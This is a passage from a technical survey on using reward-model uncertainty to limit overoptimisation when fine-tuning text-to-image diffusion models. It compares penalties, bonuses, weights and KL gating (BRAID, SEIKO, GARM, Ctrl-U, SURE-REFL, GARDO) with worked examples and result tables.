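In the last row, the Gaussian version gives a value below every member's score, which no reweighting of the members could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because a small ensemble gives little information about the distribution's shape. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is ten times the variance, so this error has a large effect on the reward.

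The paper uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the generator for simplicity, and notes that the two need not be equal. It is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that this penalty works better than one chosen by trial and error.

### How far the reward error can grow

How much caution is needed depends on how wrong the reward model can be on new data. Let $e = r - r^*$ be its error, and let $w$ be the probability of a prompt and image in the new data divided by their probability in the training data. The average error on the new data satisfies

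$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}$$

The equality rewrites the new average as a weighted average over the training data, and the inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. If the root-mean-square training error is 0.1 and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is 100, the average error on the new data can be as large as $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. On a scale from 0 to 1, an image that deserves 0 could then get a 1.

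The error can be this large. Suppose 1% of the training data shows signs with lettering, and every new prompt asks for such a sign. Then $w$ is 100 for that 1% and zero for everything else, so $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$. If the scores are perfect on the other 99% but wrong by 1 on signs, the root-mean-square training error is 0.1 and the average error on the new prompts is 1. A reward model with an error of 0.1 everywhere would have the same training error but an error of only 0.1 on the new prompts.

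Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove this bound for language models and separate prompt shift from changes in the generator:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} \;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{generator}}$$

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ depends only on how the prompts have changed. $C_{\text{generator}}$ depends on how far the generator has moved from the one that produced the reward model's training data, measured on the prompt where they differ most. In the example, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 10 even if the generator never changes. If fine-tuning raises $C_{\text{generator}}$ from 1 to 2, the bound on the average error doubles from 1 to 2.

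If the new prompts include a kind that never occurs in the training data, $w$ is infinite and there is no bound. The training error is also hard to measure, because Tang and colleagues define it against the true reward, which pairwise preferences don't reveal. They report no experiments.

The bound can be too pessimistic for GRPO because it includes errors shared by all images for a prompt, and these errors don't affect the advantages.

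### What a KL penalty leaves uncovered

A KL penalty can limit $C_{\text{generator}}$, but it has no effect on $C_{\text{prompt}}$. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit for language models. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under the penalty changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$, this maximum is 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model's training images came from the reference model, $C_{\text{generator}}$ is at most the square root of this maximum, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 148 for $\beta = 0.1$.

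For an unfamiliar prompt, however, the reference model's images may already lie outside the reward model's training data. When fine-tuning starts on a prompt for a shop sign in the Ethiopic script, the KL divergence is zero, yet the reward model's scores are already an unreliable guide to which sign is spelled correctly. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty doesn't correct such errors. For any given generator, the KL term is the same under the learned reward and the true reward, so it cancels when one objective is subtracted from the other, leaving only the reward error.

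Some uncertainty penalties have a similar gap. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers a language reward model that multiplies a feature vector by learned weights. The paper takes the lowest score that any weights close to the learned ones would give, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of the feature-based uncertainty. It estimates that uncertainty from the language model's responses before reinforcement learning, which is reasonable if the reward model learned from similar responses. But many image reward models learned from other generators' images. A penalty computed this way would measure how far an image is from those the current generator made before training, so it could be small even for images unlike any the reward model learned from.

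### Penalising both uncertainty and invalid images

Uehara and colleagues combine the two kinds of penalty in BRAID, a method for fine-tuning diffusion models with a fixed set of labelled examples. BRAID looks for the generator $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[r(y)-u(y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained generator. The first term discourages images with unreliable scores. The second keeps the samples valid, which for pictures means that they still look like natural images. Uncertainty alone can't ensure this, because a garbled picture may have features close to the training data. If the pretrained generator would almost never produce such a picture, making it common adds a lot to the KL term.

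BRAID's guarantee extends the proof above from single images to generators. Measure each generator by its average true reward minus its KL penalty. The fine-tuned generator's shortfall against any competitor is then at most

$$2\sqrt{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[u^2]}$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio between an image's probability under the competitor and its probability in the training data. If the root-mean-square uncertainty is 0.05 and no image is more than four times as likely under the competitor as in the training data, the shortfall is at most 0.2. With the same uncertainty, if the competitor makes only a kind of image found in 1% of the training data, $C$ is at least 100 and the upper limit on the shortfall is at least 1.

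The guarantee requires $u$ to be at least as large as the error on every valid image, as already described, and it also assumes that training finds the best possible generator. For a competitor whose images never occur in the data, $C$ is infinite. A more detailed version of the result can still give a finite limit if the images' features vary only in directions that the training data covers.

In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple prompts such as "cat" and "dog". They trained the reward model on 255,490 images from AVA, a photography dataset, but replaced the human ratings with scores from an existing aesthetic predictor. The true reward was that predictor's score, or zero if a vision-language model judged that the requested object was missing. The vision-language model made no mistakes when checked against human judgements of animal images.

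They tracked the version without an uncertainty penalty over four checkpoints, with 400 images at each:

| Checkpoint | Average true reward | Images missing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.789 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.228 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.870 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.484 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 389 |

At the third checkpoint, the 350 images that did contain the object averaged about 7.4, so the aesthetic score was still rising while the generator began producing images that didn't match the prompts. This version collapsed despite having the same KL penalty weight as BRAID.

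BRAID reached higher true rewards than this baseline, both with a feature-based penalty and with the lowest score from four bootstrapped reward models. The feature-based version kept its lead over a wide range of penalty strengths. Uehara and colleagues plot these comparisons without giving exact figures. They used the true reward to choose the best checkpoint for each method, so BRAID's lead is over the baseline as it was before it collapsed. Choosing the checkpoint would be harder without the true reward.

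The experiment supports pessimism as a guard against image shift but provides almost no evidence about unfamiliar prompts. The reward model received only the image, not the prompt. It also used the same CLIP features as the aesthetic predictor that defined the true reward, so its features contained everything the true reward depended on. A reward model that has to check Ethiopic spelling may lack the features it needs.

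The training method may have made the collapse worse. BRAID and its baseline follow the reward model's gradient directly through the denoising steps. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that such methods are more prone to reward hacking than methods like GRPO, which use only the final score.

### When the penalty cancels in GRPO

Adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change GRPO's advantages, and neither does subtracting the same penalty $c$ from each:

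$$\frac{(r_i-c)-(\bar r-c)}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four images have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The same penalty for all four changes no advantage, but a larger penalty for the first image changes the update completely:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage without a penalty | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Advantage after subtracting 0.3 from each | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
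| Unequal penalties | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advantage after unequal penalties | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

This is derived from the advantage formula, not from an experiment. It means pessimism can't account for uncertainty about a whole prompt. If the reward model is equally unsure about all four Ethiopic signs, the update is as large and as arbitrary with the penalty as without it.

A penalty that is the same for every image from a prompt cancels at the optimum of any KL-penalised objective, not just in GRPO, because the odds between two images depend on the difference between their rewards. This applies to BRAID when it is used with prompts. The generator controls the image but not the prompt, so it can't reduce a penalty that depends only on the prompt.

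Much of the uncertainty on an unfamiliar prompt may be shared in this way. In the earlier example with one prompt feature and one image feature, the images at $(5,1)$ and $(5,0)$ both had an uncertainty of about 5, almost all of it from the prompt. The two values differ by 0.001, and only this difference remains after GRPO subtracts the average.

GRPO turns small differences in the penalty into a full-sized update, as it does with small differences in score. Four images with equal rewards and penalties of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 again get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

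Unequal penalties can also teach the generator to ignore unusual requests. Suppose a prompt asks for a sign in the Ethiopic script. Three images show Ethiopic letters, each with a reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4. A fourth shows Latin letters, with a reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Before the penalty, the Latin sign has the lowest advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the cautious scores are 0.2 for the Ethiopic signs and 0.4 for the Latin one, which gives the Latin sign an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then favors the image that disregards the prompt, because its lettering is more familiar to the reward model. A separate check that the image contains what the prompt asked for would reduce this risk, if the check works on such prompts.

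### Adding uncertainty to decide what to label

If people can label new images during training, uncertain images become useful. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, start from the same kind of uncertainty estimate as BRAID but add it to the reward. Their method, SEIKO, repeats three steps:

1. Generate images with the current generator and collect a rating for each.
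2. Refit the reward model and its uncertainty estimate on all the ratings so far.
3. Update the generator to maximise $r + u$, minus two KL penalties.

One KL penalty keeps the search among natural images by penalizing the generator's distance from the original pretrained generator. A second penalizes its distance from the previous round's generator, which limits how far it can move in one round.

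Adding $u$ to the score directs labels to images that might be very good. Suppose a familiar image has a score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has a score of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Adding the uncertainty gives 0.8 and 0.9, so the generator moves towards images like the unfamiliar one. If people rate that image at 0.85, SEIKO has found a better image than the familiar one. If they rate it at 0.2, the refitted reward model lowers its score and the generator moves away again. With the feature formula and $\lambda = 1$, one label for an image in a feature direction without data lowers its uncertainty from 1 to 0.71, and three labels lower it to 0.5.

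The third step uses no new ratings, so people's judgements affect the generator only through the refitted reward model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that standard online reinforcement learning instead uses each piece of feedback directly in the update. Separating rating collection from generator updates lets SEIKO make many updates for each round of ratings. Uehara and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward lost during the search, and report that SEIKO needed less feedback than earlier methods on images, biological sequences and molecules.

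SEIKO uses a rating for each image. To use it with pairwise preferences, developers would need a different reward-fitting step and an uncertainty estimate for differences in reward between images. The estimate should also exclude label noise, or it would keep directing the generator to the same images on which raters disagree.

Bonuses cancel just as penalties do, so adding the same $u$ to every image for a prompt does not make the generator explore more on that prompt. Developers therefore have to directly choose which unfamiliar prompts to label, for example by ranking prompts by their average uncertainty.

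Training can also need fewer labels without an uncertainty estimate. *HERO* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on feedback that people give during training, and needed a quarter as much feedback as its baseline. It learns image features that reflect the feedback, and starts new images from the noise that produced images people liked.

### Choosing training data closer to the generator

Developers who can't buy more labels may be able to make better use of the ones they have. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to detect one attribute, such as whether a picture looks like an oil painting. The labelled data is about 60,000 real images, which can differ a lot from the generator's output.

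To find the relevant examples, they have the generator make pairs of images from the same prompt and starting noise, one with a request for the attribute and one without. They then measure how close each real image is to these generated images and adjust how often each group of real images appears in training, without changing the labels. Positive examples close to the images made with the attribute supply 38% of the training samples. Other examples stay in to preserve variety. The full method, GARM, also adds negative examples that resemble the positive ones in everything except the attribute, so that the reward model can't rely on the subject or scene.

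GARM doesn't estimate uncertainty. It tries to reduce the reward error by bringing the training distribution closer to the generator's output, which should reduce $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ in the bound above. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator with each reward model and measured the strength of the attribute with separate classifiers. The table gives average percentiles, relative to images that the original generator made when asked for the attribute:

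| Attribute | Before fine-tuning | Original training data | Matched to the generator | Full GARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular | 51.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 62.9 |
| Oil painting | 51.3 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| Vintage faded | 50.7 | 72.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |

Matching alone helped on two attributes and slightly hurt on the third, so it doesn't account for all of GARM's gains. The differences are small, the table has no error margins, and the same classifiers were used to choose the checkpoints. Image quality on oil paintings, measured by average HPSv3 score, fell from 10.82 to 9.79 with the original training data, but only to 10.15 with GARM.

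GARM can only select from existing images. If none of the 60,000 shows an Ethiopic sign, the reward model can't learn to read one from any selection. The images are also matched to the generator as it was before fine-tuning, so the match can become outdated as the generator changes.

Weng and colleagues also limit overoptimisation without an uncertainty estimate, by reducing the benefit of very high scores. They set a target $T$ at the 75th percentile of the scores of real positive examples. As the score $R$ rises, the gain from a further small increase is multiplied by

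$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{T-R}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets how gradually the gain falls. With $T = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, this factor is 0.98 at a score of 0, 0.5 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. In a test on animated video, the capped reward gave a slightly weaker style than the uncapped one (an average percentile of 68.7 compared with 69.5). Its average on VideoScore2, an automatic measure of video quality, was higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.91.

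Their version of GRPO divides by a constant fixed for each stage of training, because dividing by each group's own standard deviation would cancel much of the cap's effect. In this set-up, subtracting a shared penalty from the whole group would make the update larger when the reward model is unsure. For example, if developers subtracted 1 from every score before applying the cap, a group at the target would move below it, and the factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.88.

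### When to subtract and when to add

Subtracting uncertainty is right when the reward model will stay fixed and people will use the resulting generator. If the reward model scores an image too high, no new label will correct the score, so training will keep rewarding the error. The penalty helps only if $u$ is larger for images whose scores are more often wrong and differs between images for the same prompt.

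Adding uncertainty to the reward is right when people will label the resulting images and the reward model will be trained on those labels before anyone relies on the generator. Without the labels, this bonus makes overoptimisation worse because it raises the scores that are most likely to be wrong. Developers can train one generator with the bonus to collect labels, update the reward model on them, and then train a separate generator for release with uncertainty subtracted from the reward.

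Mathematically, uncertainty can be either subtracted from the reward or added to it. Hahami and colleagues show that if one averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards, instead of assuming an adversary, the Gaussian result becomes $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. An image whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 then counts for more than one whose reward is certainly 0.5, because the exponential gives extra weight to the high outcome. Adding uncertainty is sensible when choosing what to label next, but risky when training a generator on scores that nobody will check.

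If the uncertainty is the same for every image of a prompt, adding or subtracting it doesn't change the direction of the update. Developers can instead label images for that prompt, leave the prompt out of training, or reduce the size of its update.

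## How can uncertainty control the size and direction of an update?

A penalty that is the same for every image of a prompt has no effect in GRPO, but developers can still act on doubts about the whole prompt by giving its updates less weight. If they trust the reward model on red bicycles but not on shop signs in the Ethiopic script, they could give updates from the shop-sign prompts a quarter of the usual weight. Other methods work on single images, either by reducing the influence of a doubtful score or by pulling the generator back towards a reference model when a score looks suspiciously high.

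### Where a weight takes effect

Putting the weight on the reward doesn't work in standard GRPO. Multiplying every score for a prompt by $w$ also multiplies their standard deviation by $w$, so the advantages stay the same:

$$\frac{w\,r_i - w\,\bar r}{w\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four signs with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 have advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying the scores by $w = 0.25$ changes them to 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 but doesn't change the advantages. Applying the same weight after the division reduces the advantages to 0.34, 0.11, −0.11 and −0.34.

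With a KL penalty, the effect of the weight also depends on whether it covers the penalty. In the penalised objective without normalisation, wrongly giving the worse image a reward lead of 0.2 makes it 7.4 times as likely as it should be at $\beta = 0.1$. A weight of 0.25 on the reward alone has the same effect as raising $\beta$ to 0.4, which lowers the factor to 1.6. A weight on the whole loss, including the penalty, doesn't change the optimum for that prompt, so training moves towards the same error more slowly. That can still help, because all prompts share one network and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

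A weight on the reward also keeps its effect if the rewards are divided by a standard deviation computed across many prompts. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) write in *CANDOR* that Flow-GRPO's implementation subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. Other papers that build on Flow-GRPO give the formula with the group's own standard deviation, so developers should check their code before relying on such a weight.

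Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation makes the advantages depend again on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Suppose two prompts each have four images that score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The standard deviation over all eight scores is 0.22. If the reward model adds 3 to every score for the second prompt, the standard deviation rises to 1.52, and the advantages for both prompts shrink to about a seventh of their former size. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

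Weights can also differ between the images of one prompt. Unlike a penalty, a positive weight never changes whether an advantage is positive or negative. In the earlier example, three Ethiopic signs scored 0.6 and a Latin one scored 0.5, and subtracting the uncertainty gave the Latin sign the highest advantage. If the Ethiopic signs instead get a weight of 0.25, their advantages fall from 0.58 to 0.14, while the Latin sign stays at −1.73. Doubt about unusual images therefore doesn't become a reward for ignoring the prompt. For the same reason, weighting can't correct a wrong ranking. If a misspelt sign scores above a correct one, training still favours the misspelling, though less strongly.

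### When noise fills the advantages

Dividing score differences by the group's own spread turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages, which gives some prompts more influence than their scores justify. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the division multiplies the expected advantage by one over the spread, so each unit of reward counts ten times as much in a group with a tenth of the spread.

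The proportion of noise in the advantages depends on how much the images' true rewards differ. Suppose a reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, real differences account for 96% of the variance in the advantages. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.001, real differences account for only 1%.

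The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, which makes the update proportional to the gaps between scores. He and colleagues tested this while developing GARDO. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty to write requested words into pictures, and used HPSv3 to track image quality. After 600 steps, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11 with the division and to 8.32 without it, at almost the same text accuracy. Leaving out the division therefore prevented only about 13% of the drop, and about 6% in a similar run on GenEval. GARDO builds on Flow-GRPO, and if its code already divided by a batch-wide spread, this comparison tested little more than a change in the size of all updates.

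Without any division, the size of the update depends on the reward model's units, which Sun and colleagues address by dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation. They also raise each image's lead over the group average to a power:

$$A_i = \text{sign}(r_i-\bar r)\,|r_i-\bar r|^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a lead ten times as large has a hundred times the influence. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the full method reached an accuracy of 0.53 on GenEval, compared with 0.51 for DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image generators. With the much larger FLUX.1 Dev, the full method reached 0.67 and DanceGRPO 0.54.

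This remedy relies on large gaps reflecting real differences. That is reasonable when the errors are random noise, but missing knowledge can also produce large gaps. If a misspelt Ethiopic sign scores far above a correct one because it is brighter, the power makes the wrong update even stronger.

Pref-GRPO, which both papers discuss, replaces the scores with pairwise preferences. A preference model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A model that sees both images may notice differences that separate scores miss. But if it never declares a tie and ranks consistently, four images win 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of their comparisons however similar they are. Subtracting the mean of those win rates and dividing by their spread gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 again. The size of the update is the same, so the benefit has to come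 from more accurate rankings. He and colleagues also object to the extra computation, since a group of 24 images needs 24 scores but contains 276 pairs.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show that training on a nearly uninformative reward can make a generator much worse. They tested SOLACE's self-confidence reward, which measures how well a generator recovers noise added to its own picture. Among images for the same GenEval prompt, the reward ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 48% of the time. It consistently gave higher scores to simple images, with a correlation of −0.75 between confidence and a measure of complexity. When they trained a generator on this reward with their own recipe, its GenEval accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.47 and its pictures became simpler, though the public SOLACE checkpoint did not decline in this way. A consistent bias accumulates over many updates,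 while random errors partly average out.

### Comparing two versions of one image

Setting the weights requires an estimate of which reward scores to doubt. *Ctrl-U* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gets this estimate by having the generator produce two versions of the same picture. The generator receives a text prompt and a layout, such as a map showing which pixels should be road, building or sky. The reward model is a network that extracts the layout from the generated image. The reward is higher the closer the extracted layout is to the requested one, so it doesn't depend on human preferences.

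In each training step, they add noise to a real image at two slightly different levels, and the generator recovers an image from each. The reward model extracts a layout from both. The difference between the two extracted layouts at a pixel is its uncertainty $U$, measured by KL divergence for category maps and by absolute difference for edges and depth. If $L$ is the ordinary loss for mismatch with the requested layout, the weighted loss is

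$$L_U = \frac{L}{e^{U}} + \lambda\,U$$

The mismatch counts in full at $U = 0$ and for 37% at $U = 1$. The second term limits how much the generator can lower its loss by making the two versions disagree. Some disagreement still lowers the total when $L = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, from 2 at $U = 0$ to 1.69 at $U = 0.69$. When $L$ is below $\lambda$, any disagreement raises the total.

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-U with ControlNet++, which trains on the same kind of reward without an uncertainty weight:

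| Requested layout | Measure | ControlNet++ | Ctrl-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, ADE20K | Overlap, higher is better | 43.64 | 46.49 |
| Categories, COCO-Stuff | Overlap, higher is better | 34.56 | 49.91 |
| Soft edges | Similarity, higher is better | 0.8097 | 0.8401 |
| Line art | Similarity, higher is better | 0.8399 | 0.8488 |
| Depth | Error, lower is better | 28.32 | 25.86 |

The networks that measured these results were stronger than the ones that supplied the rewards, which makes it less likely that Ctrl-U merely exploited its reward model. Image quality also improved on all five tasks, by a standard measure of distance from real images. In a 20-person study, participants preferred Ctrl-U's images to those of four other methods.

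The gain may come from the second term rather than the weights, though. Overlap on ADE20K was 46.49 with $\lambda = 1$ but 43.47 with $\lambda = 0.1$, slightly below ControlNet++, so Ctrl-U needed a large second term to do better. That term directly trains the generator to make pictures from which the reward model extracts the same layout twice, which could help even if every pixel had equal weight. The main text compares Ctrl-U directly with unweighted reward training only through example images, which can't show whether the weights or the second term produced the gain.

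To apply the idea to text prompts, developers would need near-copies of each image, made for instance by adding a little noise and removing it again. The images already in a GRPO group wouldn't be suitable, because they are supposed to differ and the differences in their scores provide the training signal. A large change in score between near-copies would be a good reason to doubt the score, but a small change wouldn't be evidence that it is accurate, because a reward model that can't read Ethiopic may give both copies of a misspelt sign the same high score.

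### Weights from a predicted variance

SURE-LRM, the reward model that scores half-finished images, predicts a variance for each score, so its weights don't require a second generation. Li and colleagues use it in a training method called SURE-REFL. At selected denoising steps, the reward model scores the current latent, and the generator follows the gradient of the mean score through that one step. If $V$ is the total variance, the score's reliability is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{V}$, and its weight is

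$$w = w_0 + \lambda\,\min\!\big(\max(\rho/\bar\rho - 1,\,0),\,B\big)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average reliability of all samples at the same step, $w_0$ is a minimum weight, and $B$ limits how much reliability can add. Take three samples with variances of 0.25, 1 and 4. Their reliabilities are 2, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 1.17. If $w_0 = 0.5$ and both $\lambda$ and $B$ are 1, the weights are 1.21, 0.5 and 0.5. Reliable samples get extra weight, but the rule treats a slightly doubtful sample and a very doubtful one alike.

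The variance affects only the weight. Li and colleagues block its gradient, so the generator isn't directly trained to make images with low reward variance. Because a batch can contain different prompts, the rule can also give a whole prompt less weight than others, which a subtracted penalty can't do in GRPO. This requires some reliable samples in the batch. If every prompt is equally unfamiliar, all reliabilities equal the average and every sample gets $w_0$.

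The weights may not vary much in practice. If the average variances from Li and colleagues' test (0.214 on errors and 0.172 on correct rankings) held for finished images, the reliabilities would differ by about 11%. Halfway through the noise scale, the part of the variance that all samples share adds 0.5 to both variances, and the difference in reliability shrinks to about 3%.

Li and colleagues compared three generators before training, after training with DiNa-LRM (SURE-LRM's predecessor, which has no learned variance) and after SURE-REFL:

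| Generator | Measure | Before | DiNa-LRM | SURE-REFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2.1 | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.338 |
| | PickScore | 22.40 | 22.61 | 22.73 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | HPSv2.1 | 0.282 | 0.299 | 0.329 |
| | PickScore | 22.48 | 22.54 | 22.77 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.292 | 0.310 | 0.335 |
| | PickScore | 22.36 | 22.47 | 22.49 |

When ImageReward is added as a third measure, SURE-REFL ranks first in eight of nine comparisons that also include three other training methods. The results for one of those methods, LPO, are identical to the last digit on two different generators, so some of the baselines need checking.

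Li and colleagues also plotted HPSv3, which wasn't the training reward, during training. With DiNa-LRM, HPSv3 began to fall while the training reward kept rising. With SURE-REFL, the two rose together for longer and ended higher. This would be expected if the weights reduced overoptimisation, but the runs differ in reward model as well as weighting. SURE-LRM ranks images more accurately than DiNa-LRM and might have delayed the fall even with equal weights. A run with SURE-LRM's scores and constant weights would show how much the variance contributes.

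### A KL penalty for suspicious images

GARDO leaves the reward alone and uses uncertainty to decide which images get a KL penalty. He and colleagues argue that a penalty on every image slows learning where the reward is right, and that only images with misleading scores need it. To find these, GARDO compares the proxy reward with two auxiliary models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Each model's scores become win rates, the share of other images in the batch that score lower, which removes the difference in units. The uncertainty is

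$$U = \text{win rate under the proxy} - \text{average win rate under the auxiliary models}$$

If an image beats 95% of the batch under the proxy but only 30% and 40% under the auxiliary models, $U = 0.95 - 0.35 = 0.60$. An image that the proxy scores much lower than the auxiliary models do has a negative $U$ and gets no penalty, which is appropriate because training exploits scores that are too high.

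The penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest $U$. The text describes this as a share of the batch, but the pseudocode sets the threshold within each prompt's group. If the implementation follows the pseudocode, two or three of every 24 images are penalized on every prompt, so unfamiliar prompts get no extra protection.

A second rule adjusts the 10% when the average of $U$ leaves its recent range. As printed, this rule doesn't respond to how much the models disagree, because without ties every model's win rates average almost exactly one half, so $U$ averages almost zero. The average changes only when there are ties, for instance when many images get a perfect text score.

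GARDO also resets the reference model to the current generator whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, and at least every 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the generator changes, but not how far it eventually moves from its starting point. Because of these resets, developers can't use this KL term to judge whether an old calibration set still applies, and would have to measure the divergence from the original generator separately.

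The last component multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so that good images count more if they are unusual. (Since such distances are usually below 1, the printed formula mostly shrinks positive advantages, and shrinks those of near-duplicates most.)

He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on text rendering and, in separate runs, for 2,000 steps on GenEval:

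| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| No KL penalty or spread division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image, no spread division | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

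On text rendering, the model learned almost as much with GARDO as without a penalty, and HPSv3 stayed at its starting level. On GenEval, GARDO prevented most, but not all, of the loss in quality. A uniform penalty protected quality better in both runs, but the model learned less in the same number of steps. Part of that shortfall is due to slower learning, since Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run reached 0.95 on GenEval with a KL penalty on every image. However, more steps may not be enough. With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, a uniform penalty gave an accuracy of 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04. GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17 in 400 steps.

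These results don't show that the uncertainty estimate is responsible. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a run with the gate but a fixed reference model, or one with resets but no gate. The average strength of the penalty also differs, because GARDO uses a KL weight of 0.04 on about a tenth of the images, an average of 0.004 per image, while the uniform penalty in the table has a weight of 0.01. A uniform weight of 0.004 with the same resets might work as well, and so might a penalty on a random 10% of images, but the paper reports neither control.

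It is also doubtful whether $U$ measures uncertainty about the reward. In the text-rendering runs, the proxy checks spelling, while the auxiliary models respond largely to appearance. An ugly picture with the right words gets a high $U$ even though its text score is correct. The gate then checks a quality that the reward leaves out, which is useful but different from detecting a wrong score. He and colleagues ran one test with a learned preference model, HPSv2, as the proxy for training FLUX.1-dev. They report faster learning than with a uniform penalty and better scores from other reward models.

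### Drawing ten objects

He and colleagues argue that a uniform KL penalty also keeps a generator from learning things its reference model can't do. To test this, they trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven:

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL weight 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL weight 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
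| No KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Training without a penalty accounts for most of the improvement on ten objects, and GARDO adds another 10 points. On eleven objects, GARDO adds 3 points, but the table has no error margins, so this gain may be due to chance. The diversity term could explain either of GARDO's gains.

The prompts in this test are unfamiliar to the generator, but the reward comes from an object detector, which doesn't need human comparisons of such pictures to count ten objects. ImageReward would have given the generator no reliable signal, because its rankings were no better than chance at six objects. The test therefore supports the claim about exploration but doesn't show how well GARDO works when prompts are unfamiliar to the reward model.

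*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested Flow-GRPO's public checkpoints on GenEval prompts not used in training. When images had to contain the exact number of objects, accuracy on counting prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.94 with a KL penalty and to 0.96 without one. The starting generator could match 0.94 if a judge picked the best of eight attempts, so training mostly made existing successes more frequent. Prompts for ten objects were much harder in He and colleagues' test, where GARDO reached 38%. At a 1% success rate per image, the starting generator would need about 48 attempts to match that.

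Zhang and Liu also give an example in which the KL penalty prevented both learning and reward hacking. For the prompt "a purple bear", the starting generator drew a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. After training with the penalty, the generator still drew the toy. After training without it, the generator drew the kind of bear the detector counted as correct, always in the same pale style. The penalty prevented a higher detector score, but it also preserved a reasonable answer to the prompt that was marked wrong because of a flaw in the reward.

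### Scores that training did not optimise

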